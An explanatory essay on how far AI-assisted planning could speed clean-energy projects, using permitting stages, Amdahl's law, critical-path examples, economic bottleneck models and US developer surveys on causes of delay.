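# Could much better planning speed up decarbonization? What AI can and cannot do about permits, construction and politics

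## How fast is decarbonization going, and what does each project have to pass through?

Decarbonization means cutting carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from energy use towards zero, mostly by replacing fossil fuels with clean electricity. Solar farms, wind farms, reactors and batteries replace coal and gas plants, while cars, heating and factories switch from burning fuel to using electricity. This takes a very large number of building projects. For each one, someone has to find a site, get permission, raise money, buy equipment and install it. Large projects often take longer to reach construction than to build. Much of that early period is spent on cognitive work (thinking, calculating, reading, writing, designing), and AI can now do a growing share of it. How much sooner AI could bring emissions down depends on how fast construction is already going and who controls each step.

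### The pace in late 2026

Energy-related emissions rose about 0.4% in 2025 to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes, according to *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The weather accounted for around half of the increase from burning fuel. Emissions may now be falling. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists, projects a 0.4% drop in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes on a slightly different count, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The projection ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The expected drop comes largely from oil, because the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions are still rising slightly.

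That dip is far smaller than climate targets require. Cutting emissions in a straight line from 38.2 billion tonnes to zero in 2050 would mean a drop of about 1.6 billion tonnes every year, roughly ten times the drop projected for 2026. Carbon Brief reports that the growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Other things equal, that growth would have to be one and a half times as fast to hold emissions level. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a summary of the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that emissions might have peaked in 2025 but that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

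Construction is going fast. Countries added 800 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Technology* (2026), the review's chapter on solar and wind. A gigawatt is about the full output of one large nuclear reactor, though a solar farm averages a quarter of its full output or less over the year. Solar made up more than 600 GW and wind about 160 GW. China built nearly 500 GW, while the United States built 49 GW, a tenth less than in 2024. These totals exclude battery storage, which added on the order of 100 GW.

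The pace is usually judged against a pledge made at COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030. *Delivering on the UAE Consensus* (2025), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), notes that the pledge rests on a scenario for holding warming to 1.5°C. By IRENA's count, which is lower than the IEA's, the world added 693 GW in 2025 and ended the year with 5.15 terawatts (5,150 GW) installed, against a goal of 11.2 terawatts. If the 2025 growth rate holds, the shortfall in 2030 will be only about 0.6 terawatts, according to Muser Press' *Renewables hit record in 2025, but world must move faster* (2026).

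That makes the gap look smaller than it is. The growth rate is about 15.5% a year, compounded, so annual additions would have to double to about 1,400 GW by 2030. If additions stayed at the 2025 level, the world would miss the goal by about 2.6 terawatts. Meeting it would take an average of roughly 1,200 GW a year, according to Twidale's 2026 Reuters report, *Global renewable deployment must double to hit 2030 climate target, report says*. Additions are instead dipping in 2026, the first year of that period, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026*.

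The IEA's own forecast has the tripling arriving around 2032, with an "accelerated case" that gets there in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026). In the previous year's edition, the IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*, the accelerated case assumed that countries shorten permitting, invest more in grids, make policy steadier and reduce the risk for lenders. If the new case rests on much the same assumptions, all of that together moves the date by about a year. That is a modest gain for a long list of reforms, although capacity in 2030 would also be about 20% higher than in the main case, if EconoTimes has the comparison right. (The phrase there is "capacity growth", so the 20% probably applies to what countries add and not to the whole installed fleet.)

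Progress varies widely between technologies. Solar, batteries and electric vehicles keep exceeding forecasts, according to *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*, from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and research bodies. In October 2025 the IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* put the growth outlook for offshore wind about a quarter below the previous year's, citing policy changes, supply bottlenecks and rising costs. The European Union installed only 1 GW of offshore wind in 2025. Grids need nearly $1 trillion of investment a year to 2030, Twidale reported, but got $525 billion in 2025. Nuclear power in the West has been slower still. Builders started the French reactor Flamanville 3 in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012, but it first sent power to the grid in December 2024.

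Cost explains much of this split, since solar panels and batteries have become very cheap. The technologies that are doing well also need approval from fewer people. A household can buy an electric car without a public hearing. The IEA estimates that Pakistan added around 10 GW of solar in 2025, almost all of it in small distributed systems. But many people have a say over an offshore wind farm or a long power line, because each is a single large project in a particular place.

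### One solar farm, from idea to first power

A large American solar farm falls somewhere in the middle. Suppose a developer wants to build 200 megawatts (a fifth of a gigawatt) on well over a thousand acres of private farmland. The table lists the project's stages in rough order. The grid stage has the best national statistics. The times for land, local permits, contracts, finance and construction are rules of thumb and vary a lot between states.

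| Stage | Who decides | Document that ends it | Usual length | Can it overlap with other stages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and land rights | Landowners | Option to lease or buy | 6–12 months | Little; the grid application needs it |
| Grid application | Grid operator or utility | Interconnection agreement | Over 3 years | Yes, with permits and contract talks |
| Local and state permits | County board or state siting agency | Land-use permit | 1–2 years | Yes, with grid studies |
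| Federal permits, if any | Federal agencies | Permit or record of decision | Often several years | Yes, with grid studies |
| Power sale | A utility or large company | Power purchase agreement | 6–12 months | Yes, but the price depends on grid costs |
| Finance | Banks and investors | Signed loan and investment contracts | 3–6 months | Little; lenders want the rows above settled |
| Equipment | Manufacturers | Supply contract, then delivery | Months for panels, often years for large transformers | Yes, if the developer pays early |
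| Construction | Developer and contractor | Completion certificate | 12–18 months | Yes, with the grid owner's own works |
| Energization | Grid operator | Permission to operate | Weeks to months | No |

Developers secure land first because federal rules now require most of them to prove that they control the site when they apply to connect to the grid. They typically buy land options, which cost little and lapse if the project is canceled.

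The grid application then determines how quickly much of the remaining work can proceed. Engineers at the grid operator model how the new plant would affect the network, identify which lines or substations need upgrading, and estimate the cost. The process ends with an interconnection agreement, a contract that permits the connection and says who pays for what. In the regions with data, the median project in 2025 took well over three years to get from application to signature and more than five to reach operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities. Even after signing, more than 40% of projects withdraw.

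While the engineers work, the developer applies for permits, which are a government's written permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The most important one for this farm usually comes from the county, where an elected or appointed board holds a hearing and votes on whether panels may replace crops, and on what terms. In some states, a state agency decides instead.

Federal permits get more attention in Washington than they deserve for a project like this one. Fewer than 5% of 1,883 wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed any of the three most laborious, according to Brookings' *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition*. These are an environmental impact statement (the longest form of review under the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA), a permit to disturb wetlands, and a plan for protecting endangered species. A wind or solar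 farm on private land, away from wetlands and endangered species, will normally need none of them.

Projects that do need federal permits can wait a long time. In a sample of energy and transmission projects, Brookings found a median of 109 months between the first and last federal milestones for those that started in 2007–2015, and 47 months for those that started in 2016–2023. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it because the data stop in 2023. A project that started in 2016 could have recorded at most eight years, less than the earlier median of about nine years.

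In practice, the contract and the loan both have to wait for the cost of grid upgrades, even though on paper they run alongside the other steps. The buyer wants a firm price for the power, the developer can't offer one without knowing the upgrade cost, and the bank wants to see both figures. A late grid study therefore holds up the buyer and the bank as well.

Construction is one of the quicker parts, often taking about a year for crews to drive posts, mount panels, lay cable and build a substation. But Brookings reports that the median time from signing the interconnection agreement to commercial operation has grown from about one year in 2009 to almost two and a half. Developers spend part of the extra time finishing permits and waiting for equipment, and the grid owner may still have to complete its own upgrades.

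### Lines, reactors and mines

A long power line needs an unbroken route, so one landowner's refusal in the middle forces a detour or a legal fight over compulsory purchase. A solar developer can instead redraw the edge of the site if a farmer refuses to lease land. A line that crosses several states generally needs approval from each of them, often from counties as well, and from federal agencies where it crosses federal land. Someone also has to decide which customers or states pay for a line that many of them share (cost allocation). It is not unusual for a line to take ten years from proposal to operation. Brookings cites a finding that transmission projects needing a full environmental impact statement take seven times as long as typical ones, but these also tend to be the largest and most difficult lines, so the review can't account for the whole difference.

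A single national regulator handles most of the permitting for a nuclear plant, and construction takes longer than permitting. The company behind two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The first reactor entered service in 2023, about seven years late. An instant licence would have saved at most four of the fifteen years between application and operation.

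Geologists have to drill for years to learn how much ore a deposit holds and how good it is. Only then can the company design the pit and processing plant, apply for permits and look for money. Getting from discovery to production commonly takes well over a decade. Because the deposit can't be moved, the company has to deal with whichever government has jurisdiction over it, whereas a solar developer who meets a hostile county can try the next one.

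### Planning, and the authority to decide

Planning here includes analysis (which sites have sun, spare grid capacity and willing neighbours), design (where the panels, roads and cables go), scheduling (what to order before the permit arrives and what to delay) and coordination (getting the developer, grid owner, county and bank to work from the same dates and numbers). Nearly all of this is cognitive work, including the coordination, which is mostly messages, documents and meetings.

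None of it includes the authority to approve the project, which belongs to the people in the table's second column. Each of their decisions is a veto point, a stage at which a person, court, agency, local council or legislature can stop or stall the project. The list is incomplete, since a neighbour who sues over the county's permit adds a judge. In Tennessee, a wind farm of more than one megawatt needs permission from both a state commission and the local government, Brookings notes, and even a perfect application to one cannot overcome a refusal by the other.

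Local rules show the difference. Dunn County, North Dakota, requires wind developers to submit two paper copies of their site plans on high-quality 30-by-36-inch sheets. This is a nuisance, but a developer with the right software and a large printer can deal with it in an afternoon. Other places limit a wind farm's noise to 30 decibels, which is quieter than the wind itself. No turbine layout can meet that limit, and Brookings counts it among the ordinances that forbid wind power without saying so. A good planner would spot the rule on the first day and build somewhere else, saving the developer money and possibly years, but the county would stay closed to wind until its board voted to change the rule.

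## How much can extra intelligence speed up a process with many steps?

Spotting a restrictive noise rule on the first day saves a developer some time, but how much sooner the wind farm opens depends on how long everything else takes. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked on a similar problem in the 1960s, when engineers could speed up part of a computer's work but not the rest. His argument is a reasonable starting point for thinking about building projects.

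### Amdahl's law

Take a project of T years in which each step follows the last. A fraction p of that time goes on cognitive work, and AI makes this work s times as fast. The cognitive work used to take pT years and now takes pT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels T and leaves the speed-up, S:

`S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)`

Since p/s can't fall below zero, S can't rise above 1/(1 − p).

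Suppose cognitive work takes up 3.2 years (40%) of an eight-year project and everything else takes 4.8 years. If AI makes the cognitive work ten times as fast, the project takes 5.1 years. If the cognitive work takes no time, the project still takes 4.8 years, only about four months less. The table gives the project's length for other values of p.

| Share of the time that is cognitive work | Thinking twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
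|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 years | 6.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 40% | 6.4 years | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 60% | 5.6 years | 3.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

Doubling the speed of steps that take up 80% of a project's time saves as much time as making steps that take up 40% instantaneous. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how much of the project AI can speed up, and surprisingly little on whether AI is very good or perfect.

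The share p is measured in calendar time rather than labor, and the two shares can differ greatly. An engineer might spend two weeks on a grid study that has waited for a year. If it waited because the grid operator has too few engineers, AI could clear the backlog, so the whole year counts toward p. If the delay comes from a fixed public comment period or a board that meets once a month, that time doesn't count.

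*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from medicine. American regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technology far more than institutions. They compare a tenfold speed-up to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

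### Steps that run side by side

Amdahl's formula treats a project as a single sequence of steps, but developers do many things at once. The small network below shows the steps for a solar farm, with durations in months. The durations are invented but close to typical for a large American project. Each step can start once every step joined to it on the left has finished, and the developer pays for the transformer as soon as the land is secure.

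```
             +-- Grid study (36) ------+
             |                         +-- Finance (6) --+
Site (9) ----+-- County permit (18) ---+                 +-- Construction (15)
             |                                           |
             +-- Transformer delivery (30) --------------+
```

Three routes run from left to right. The route through the grid study takes 9 + 36 + 6 + 15 = 66 months, the one through the county permit takes 48, and the one through the transformer takes 54. The project can't finish before the longest route does, so it takes 66 months, and the grid route is the critical path. The permit could take 18 months longer without delaying the project. If AI cut the permit from 18 months to one day, the farm would still open on the same date.

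Now suppose the developer speeds up one step after another, keeping each gain.

| Change | Grid route | Permit route | Transformer route | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 48 | 54 | 66 months |
| Grid study cut from 36 to 12 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 54 months |
| Transformer cut from 30 to 15 | 42 | 48 | 39 | 48 months |
| County permit cut from 18 to 6 | 42 | 36 | 39 | 42 months |

Shortening the grid study by 24 months shortens the project by only 12, because the transformer then becomes the critical step. Once the developer shortens that step, the permit becomes critical, and once the permit is shortened, the grid study is critical again. In total, the developer cuts 51 months from individual steps and opens the farm 24 months sooner.

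The same permit reform that saved no time at the start saves six months at the end, so a tool's value depends on what else has already improved. A permit office could truthfully report that new software saved it a year per application even if no solar farm in the state opened any earlier.

Real durations also vary. If one county in five takes 48 months to issue its permit, projects there take 78 months and the average rises from 66 months to 68.4. Bringing the slow counties up to the usual speed would save 2.4 months on average, though most projects would gain nothing.

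### What AI agents can finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves using ordinary software, finish tasks delegated by its own researchers. In October the agents finished without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the gain may come from picking more suitable tasks.

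AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. These tasks are not power engineering, but a grid study or a permit application also consists largely of reading documents, running software and writing up the result, so the figures are probably a fair guide to what is possible there.

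An AI agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of labor, but someone has to check its work to find the failures. OpenAI released a batch of AI-produced mathematics on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A sign error in a grid study could overload a line, so an engineer will want to check the study before signing it. Checking is itself a step, so if AI writes the study in an hour and the engineer takes three weeks to check it, those three weeks remain on the critical path.

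AI research is close to a best case for extra intelligence, since nearly all of it happens on computers. OpenAI's agents now run for an average of 5.7 working days per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. The measured speedup in progress is much smaller. The Rundown AI reports that METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

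These are two different companies, and METR's estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, did not come from a controlled experiment. Still, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 if 47% of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. The number could soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

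### Why output levels off

Amdahl's law is about time. Economists have a close relative of it for output, which they use when production needs two inputs that can't fully replace each other:

`Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5I^r)^(1/r)`

Here Y is output, K is physical capability (crews, cranes, factories, copper) and I is intelligence. r sets how easily one input can replace the other. When r = 1, the formula is a plain average, so enough intelligence can make up for any shortage of cranes. When r is below zero, the two inputs are strong complements, and the scarcer one largely determines output.

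If r = −1 and K = 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2I/(1 + I). Output is 1 when intelligence is 1, 1.8 when it is 9, and 1.98 when it is 99. Output never reaches 2, however large I grows. This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 1/2 and I in place of s.

The value chosen for r determines whether there is a ceiling and how high it is, so the argument is only as good as that choice. At r = −0.5 output can at most quadruple, and at r = −2 it can rise by at most 41%. If r is zero or above, there is no ceiling. Where there is a ceiling, raising K raises it in proportion, so once intelligence is abundant, nearly all further growth has to come from physical capability.

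In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Kording and the labor economist Marinescu (2025) apply this formula to a whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a person or machine on site. Demanding mental work, such as surgery or arguing a case in court, counts as physical if it has to happen in person. By that test, a county hearing on a solar farm is physical too.

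Kording's *Intelligence saturation* gives a plain-language example of a baseball player with an infinitely good brain who still misses balls that are too far away or too fast.

They treat physical capability as nearly fixed because it grows so much more slowly than AI. They estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. If AI grows without limit and the physical sector doesn't grow at all, output levels off.

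The level at which output stops rising depends on how easily the two sectors substitute for each other. Kording and Marinescu say they have no direct measurement of this, so they borrow a figure for how easily American manufacturers swap machines and workers. That figure corresponds to an r of about −0.67, which would let output rise to 2.8 times its starting level in the simple formula with equal weights.

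The historical evidence here is suggestive at best. Computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak, even though their prices fell enormously. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. But those chatbots were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, and firms usually haven't reorganized around a tool they have just bought.

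A more serious problem, raised by a reader of Kording's post, is that if robots are held back mainly by poor software, better AI would improve them too, and the physical sector would no longer be fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and expect AI to cause an explosive expansion of industry.

### How the ceiling moves when AI does more kinds of work

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models how AI could affect the rate of progress in research. He treats research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to one outcome, such as a better drug or solar cell. People can do all of the tasks and machines can do some, but a laboratory uses a machine only where it is cheaper per unit of work. The laboratory divides a fixed budget to get the fastest progress. How much AI speeds up progress then depends on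 three quantities: the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which Jones measures with a number that plays the same role as r.

Jones uses −1 as the main example for that number. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. The study compared research teams with different people, not different machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones also argues from experience that although a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take a lifetime by hand, economics has not advanced anything like that much faster.

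If a third of the research budget goes to machines, making them all infinitely productive speeds up progress by a factor of 2.25. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the others need things like microscopes and particle accelerators, the factor is 1.44. The speedup can be much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely capable AI, the limit is a factor of 4 if it takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 if it takes over 90%.

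That range explains much of the disagreement about AI. Mathematics is nearly all cognitive work, and AI has had a dramatic effect there. In a 2026 article in his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith notes that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, but that most people still live much as they did before. Jones expects only modest gains, even from superintelligence, in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort.

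Jones's figures overstate the possible speed-up for a solar farm in one respect. When p is one third, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1.5, while Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 times 1.5. The extra factor appears because the laboratory no longer spends a third of its money on machines and can hire more researchers for the slow tasks instead. A developer who saves money on paperwork can hire a second construction crew but not a second county board, so Amdahl's lower figure is the better guide for steps that end in an official decision.

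Bottlenecks can also be nested. The same averaging that limited the speedup in the laboratory applies to the whole economy, so faster solar cell research speeds up decarbonization only as far as the other steps allow. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, quotes another economist, Charles Jones, as saying that growth is determined by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

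### What intelligence runs up against

So far we have calculated the limit on the speedup by assuming that only the steps labeled "thinking" get faster. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, examines what the other steps consist of. He imagines what millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners could do in five to ten years, and borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may likewise gain little from more intelligence.

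Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. His examples come mostly from biology and physics, but all five have counterparts in energy.

- The physical world has its own speed. Concrete needs time to cure, and a survey of migrating birds has to wait for the migration.
- Data may not exist yet. Nobody knows how much ore lies under a hill until someone drills.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Next year's wind is one, and next year's election may be another.
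- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei gives nuclear power as an example of a technology that works but has had much less effect than it could have had, because of regulation or misplaced fears.
- Physical laws are absolute. No software will get more energy out of a solar panel than the sunlight puts in.

He then argues that intelligence is "heavily bottlenecked" by these limits at first, but can be used to get around most of them over time, with physical law as the exception. Instead of waiting for animal experiments, a biologist might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Governments might create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

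Amodei also judges where intelligence is scarce by looking at who made past discoveries and when. In biology, a few people made many of the great discoveries, several each, and many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Both patterns suggest that good ideas were scarce.

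The equivalent for energy would be to look for developers who regularly finish years ahead of others under the same rules, in similar places and with the same equipment. If there are many, the slower developers lack skills that AI can spread. If good and bad developers all wait about as long, something other than skill is holding them up.

Economists tend to doubt that institutions will change so easily. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human failings and legal constraints as more limiting than he does. Amodei comes close to agreeing on this point. He writes that his ideas for using AI to improve courts and public services are much less certain than his forecasts for biology. This matters a lot for energy, where public bodies are responsible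 for so many of the slow steps.

### Three ways to save time

The strict Amdahl calculation treats the list of steps as fixed, but Amodei argues that the list will change. AI can save time on a project in three ways, and the calculation covers only one of them.

In a direct speed-up, someone does the same step faster. For example, an engineer finishes the grid study in a month instead of a year. The limits from Amdahl's law and the critical path apply in full, so the shortest possible time in the eight-year example is 4.8 years.

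Working around a step means choosing a site, design or technology that avoids it. Suppose the 4.8 years of work other than thinking include a two-year dispute over a wetlands permit, and AI finds an equally sunny site without wetlands. If thinking also took no time, the project would take 2.8 years instead of the supposed minimum of 4.8, because it would no longer need the permit.

The fixed-list calculation leaves out the time a developer could save by choosing a site that requires fewer steps. For a single developer with a free choice of sites, this may be the largest effect of better planning. But developers already choose sites to avoid trouble, which is probably one reason so few wind and solar projects need the heaviest federal reviews. Data on past projects therefore already reflect part of this gain.

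Good sites also run out. If a region's grid has room for ten more solar farms without new lines, the first developer with excellent software finds one of those sites and saves years. But when fifty developers have the same software, forty of them find the sites already taken.

Changing the constraint means altering the law, price, contract or public attitude that makes a step slow. A county board that repeals its 30-decibel limit removes that obstacle for every later wind farm, so the benefit doesn't run out as more developers use it. AI could draft the new ordinance in minutes, model the noise at each house and work out what compensation would leave the neighbors better off. But the board still has to vote for it, and people who oppose the wind farm can use AI too. Better analysis could make approval more likely, but neither Amdahl's formula nor the economists' models can be used to estimate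 how much.

The objection holds for individual projects, especially small ones that could go almost anywhere. It is weaker for a whole country, which eventually has to build on the awkward sites, and for mines and transmission lines, which are tied to particular places. In those cases, a large gain depends on somebody changing the constraint.

### Faster projects and more projects

A critical path determines latency, the time one project takes. The effect on the climate depends on throughput, the amount of clean capacity a country completes each year. Either can change without the other. A factory might take a week to make each battery and still turn out ten thousand a day.

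Suppose a country starts 100 GW of projects every year and each takes eight years, so it also finishes 100 GW a year. Then instant thinking cuts the time for every new project to 4.8 years. The first new projects open in year 4.8, while old ones keep opening until year 8. For those 3.2 years the country completes 200 GW a year, then goes back to 100. It ends up 320 GW ahead of where it would have been and stays that far ahead.

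Suppose the country had instead doubled the number of projects it starts, with each still taking eight years. It would gain no extra capacity until year 8, but from then on it would gain an extra 100 GW every year. A little after year 11, it would overtake the country with the fast projects.

Shorter projects therefore give an early, one-off gain, while a lasting rise in throughput requires running more projects at once. Either way, the country needs twice the panels, transformers and electricians, for three years if projects get shorter and permanently if more run at once. If factories are already selling everything they make, projects that get permits faster just wait longer for equipment. Kording and Marinescu's model describes this situation, in which intelligence is plentiful and the supply of everything else is fixed.

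AI is well suited to increasing how much desk work gets done, because a data center can run many copies of a system at once. Smith argues in Noahpinion that this matters more than whether any one copy is smarter than a person. A planning office with three staff has to work through a hundred applications a few at a time, while AI agents could start on all of them the same afternoon.

However, the wait may not get shorter. When a queue's length is steady, the average wait is the number of applications in the queue divided by the number that leave it each year. A grid operator with 1,000 applications that processes 250 a year keeps developers waiting for four years. If AI lets it process 500 a year, the wait falls to two. But AI also makes applications easier to write. If the queue grows to 2,000, the wait is four years again, though the operator processes twice as many applications a year.

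Throughput also depends on what share of projects are completed. Fewer than 60 of every 100 American projects that sign an interconnection agreement get built, because so many withdraw late. If developers could predict which projects would fail and put the money into better ones, so that 80 got built, output would rise by at least a third even if no step became faster. Whether AI could help them predict this depends on why projects fail.

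## What delays and cancels clean-energy projects?

Researchers mostly learn why American projects fail by asking the companies that develop them. In spring 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory emailed a survey to people who develop large wind and solar farms and got 123 usable replies, a response rate of 19.2%. The respondents worked for 62 companies, which had built about half of the country's recent wind and solar capacity.

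*Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report* (Nilson, Hoen and Rand, 2024) found that projects typically took four to six years from the first local contact to commercial operation. About a fifth of respondents said more than six years was typical, for both wind and solar. About half of projects ran at least six months late, and developers canceled at least 30%.

A canceled solar project cost its developer more than $2 million on average, and a canceled wind project more than $7.5 million. Given the average size of these projects, that is very roughly $20,000 per megawatt for solar and $35,000 for wind. Delays cost far more, about $200,000 per megawatt for both, according to Electrical Contractor's *Study reveals concerns over social factors affecting development in wind and solar*. That is more than a tenth of the cost of building a solar farm. This makes sense because developers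 gave up 90% of the canceled projects before they had a permit, while 41% of the delayed projects had their worst delays during construction, when developers have already committed much of the money. But the delay figure comes from only 25 projects.

Nilson and colleagues asked respondents to name up to three leading causes of delays and cancellations over the past five years, and then the primary causes for the last project they had canceled and the last one that had run late. The table shows where each cause ranked.

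| Cause | Cancellations, past five years | Delays, past five years | Last canceled project | Last delayed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ordinances or zoning | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Grid connection | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Community opposition | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No buyer for the power | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental restrictions | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Supply chain | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lack of funding | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

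(The ranks follow charts that show wind and solar together, so the order for wind alone may differ a little. Some minor causes are left out.)

*Halfway up the ladder* (Nilson, Rand and colleagues, 2024) reports that most wind developers and most solar developers put local ordinances, grid connection and community opposition among the top three causes. The two groups differed mainly over supply chains, which about half of the solar developers named as a leading cause of delay.

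The ranking of causes changes a lot with the question. Local ordinances rank first for cancellations over five years but sixth for the last canceled project. The counting may explain some of this, since one of three causes given for the last project counted as only a third. Supply chains rise from sixth to second, probably because the latest cancellations came soon after the pandemic disrupted deliveries.

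The mix of respondents also matters, because two-thirds of them worked directly on community engagement and probably thought of counties first. *Outlook for Pending Generation in the PJM Interconnection Queue* (Silverman, Wendling and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 30 developers whose projects were well advanced in the queue of PJM, the largest US grid operator. The developers rated each obstacle from 1 (no impact) to 5 (decisive). For active projects, the worst obstacle was the length of the grid study, which scored 4.5, while siting or permitting scored 3.9. Other obstacles more often made developers give up. For projects they had stopped or paused, rising equipment costs scored 4.0, siting or permitting 3.8 and the grid study only 3.2. At most 15 developers rated these projects, so small differences in the scores mean little.

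### Newer figures

The Berkeley survey was done before the federal government turned against wind and solar in 2025 and before data centers pushed up demand for power so sharply, but the complaints have hardly changed. In March 2026 the American Clean Power Association, a trade group, counted 59 GW of delayed clean-energy projects, with an average delay of 19 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026). The group blamed slow grid connection, supply constraints and regulation. SEIA, the solar trade association, estimates in its *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) that permitting problems affect 30% of early-stage projects.

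U.S. government statistics look much better. Projects with about 20% of planned solar capacity reported a delay in the third quarter of 2025, down from 25% a year earlier, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date* (2025). Many of those delays last only a month or two, and developers cancel less than 1% of planned capacity in a typical month.

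These figures don't really conflict with the survey. The agency starts its monthly tracking twelve months before a project's planned opening, and by then most of the projects that were going to fail already have. Most of the waiting happens in the years before that, which nobody tracks nearly as well.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

For 58% of the most recently canceled projects, the developer named two or three primary causes. The effect of a reform then depends on how the causes combine. Suppose a solar farm faces both an expensive grid upgrade and a low price for its power. If it could survive either problem alone, solving one would save it. But if the county has banned solar farms and the grid has no room, solving only the grid problem would not save the project. The developer would name two causes in both cases, so the answers don't show whether solving one problem would have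 been enough. Delays are a little simpler, since 63% had only one primary cause.

One cause of delay can also lead to another. One developer told Nilson and colleagues that they had discussed a project openly with the community for about three years before applying for a permit. During that time, opponents organized, spread misinformation, launched recalls of supportive local officials and eventually won new zoning restrictions on solar. The developer could fairly blame community opposition, a local ordinance or the long wait. Waiting for a grid connection can do similar damage by giving opponents more time to organize. S&P Global (2025) quotes an industry speaker as saying, "Time kills deals." A slow grid study may therefore cause a cancellation that a survey later records as the result of local opposition.

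Developers may also blame whichever obstacle they met last. If a county bans solar in the fourth year of a project, the developer may blame the ban, even if a faster grid study would have let the developer finish in the third year.

PJM, however, is quoted by Silverman and colleagues as saying that about 40 GW of projects had completed PJM's studies by the end of 2023 but had not finished construction, because of problems such as siting, supply chains and financing. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *As PJM reopens interconnection queue experts warn damage to Maryland's clean energy* (2026) quotes a critic who says PJM is blaming developers for delays that begin with PJM, arguing that no sensible lender will commit money indefinitely.

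Comparing the dates of restrictions and cancellations can help test such claims. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) covers data centers, which often face similar fights with counties. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of the projects in counties with early restrictions, against 47% of the others. The restrictions probably don't explain the whole gap. Of the 24 projects that developers canceled in the first group, ten were canceled before the restriction, six in the same month and eight afterwards. Some of the recorded cancellation dates may be too late, so fewer than eight may have been canceled after the restriction.

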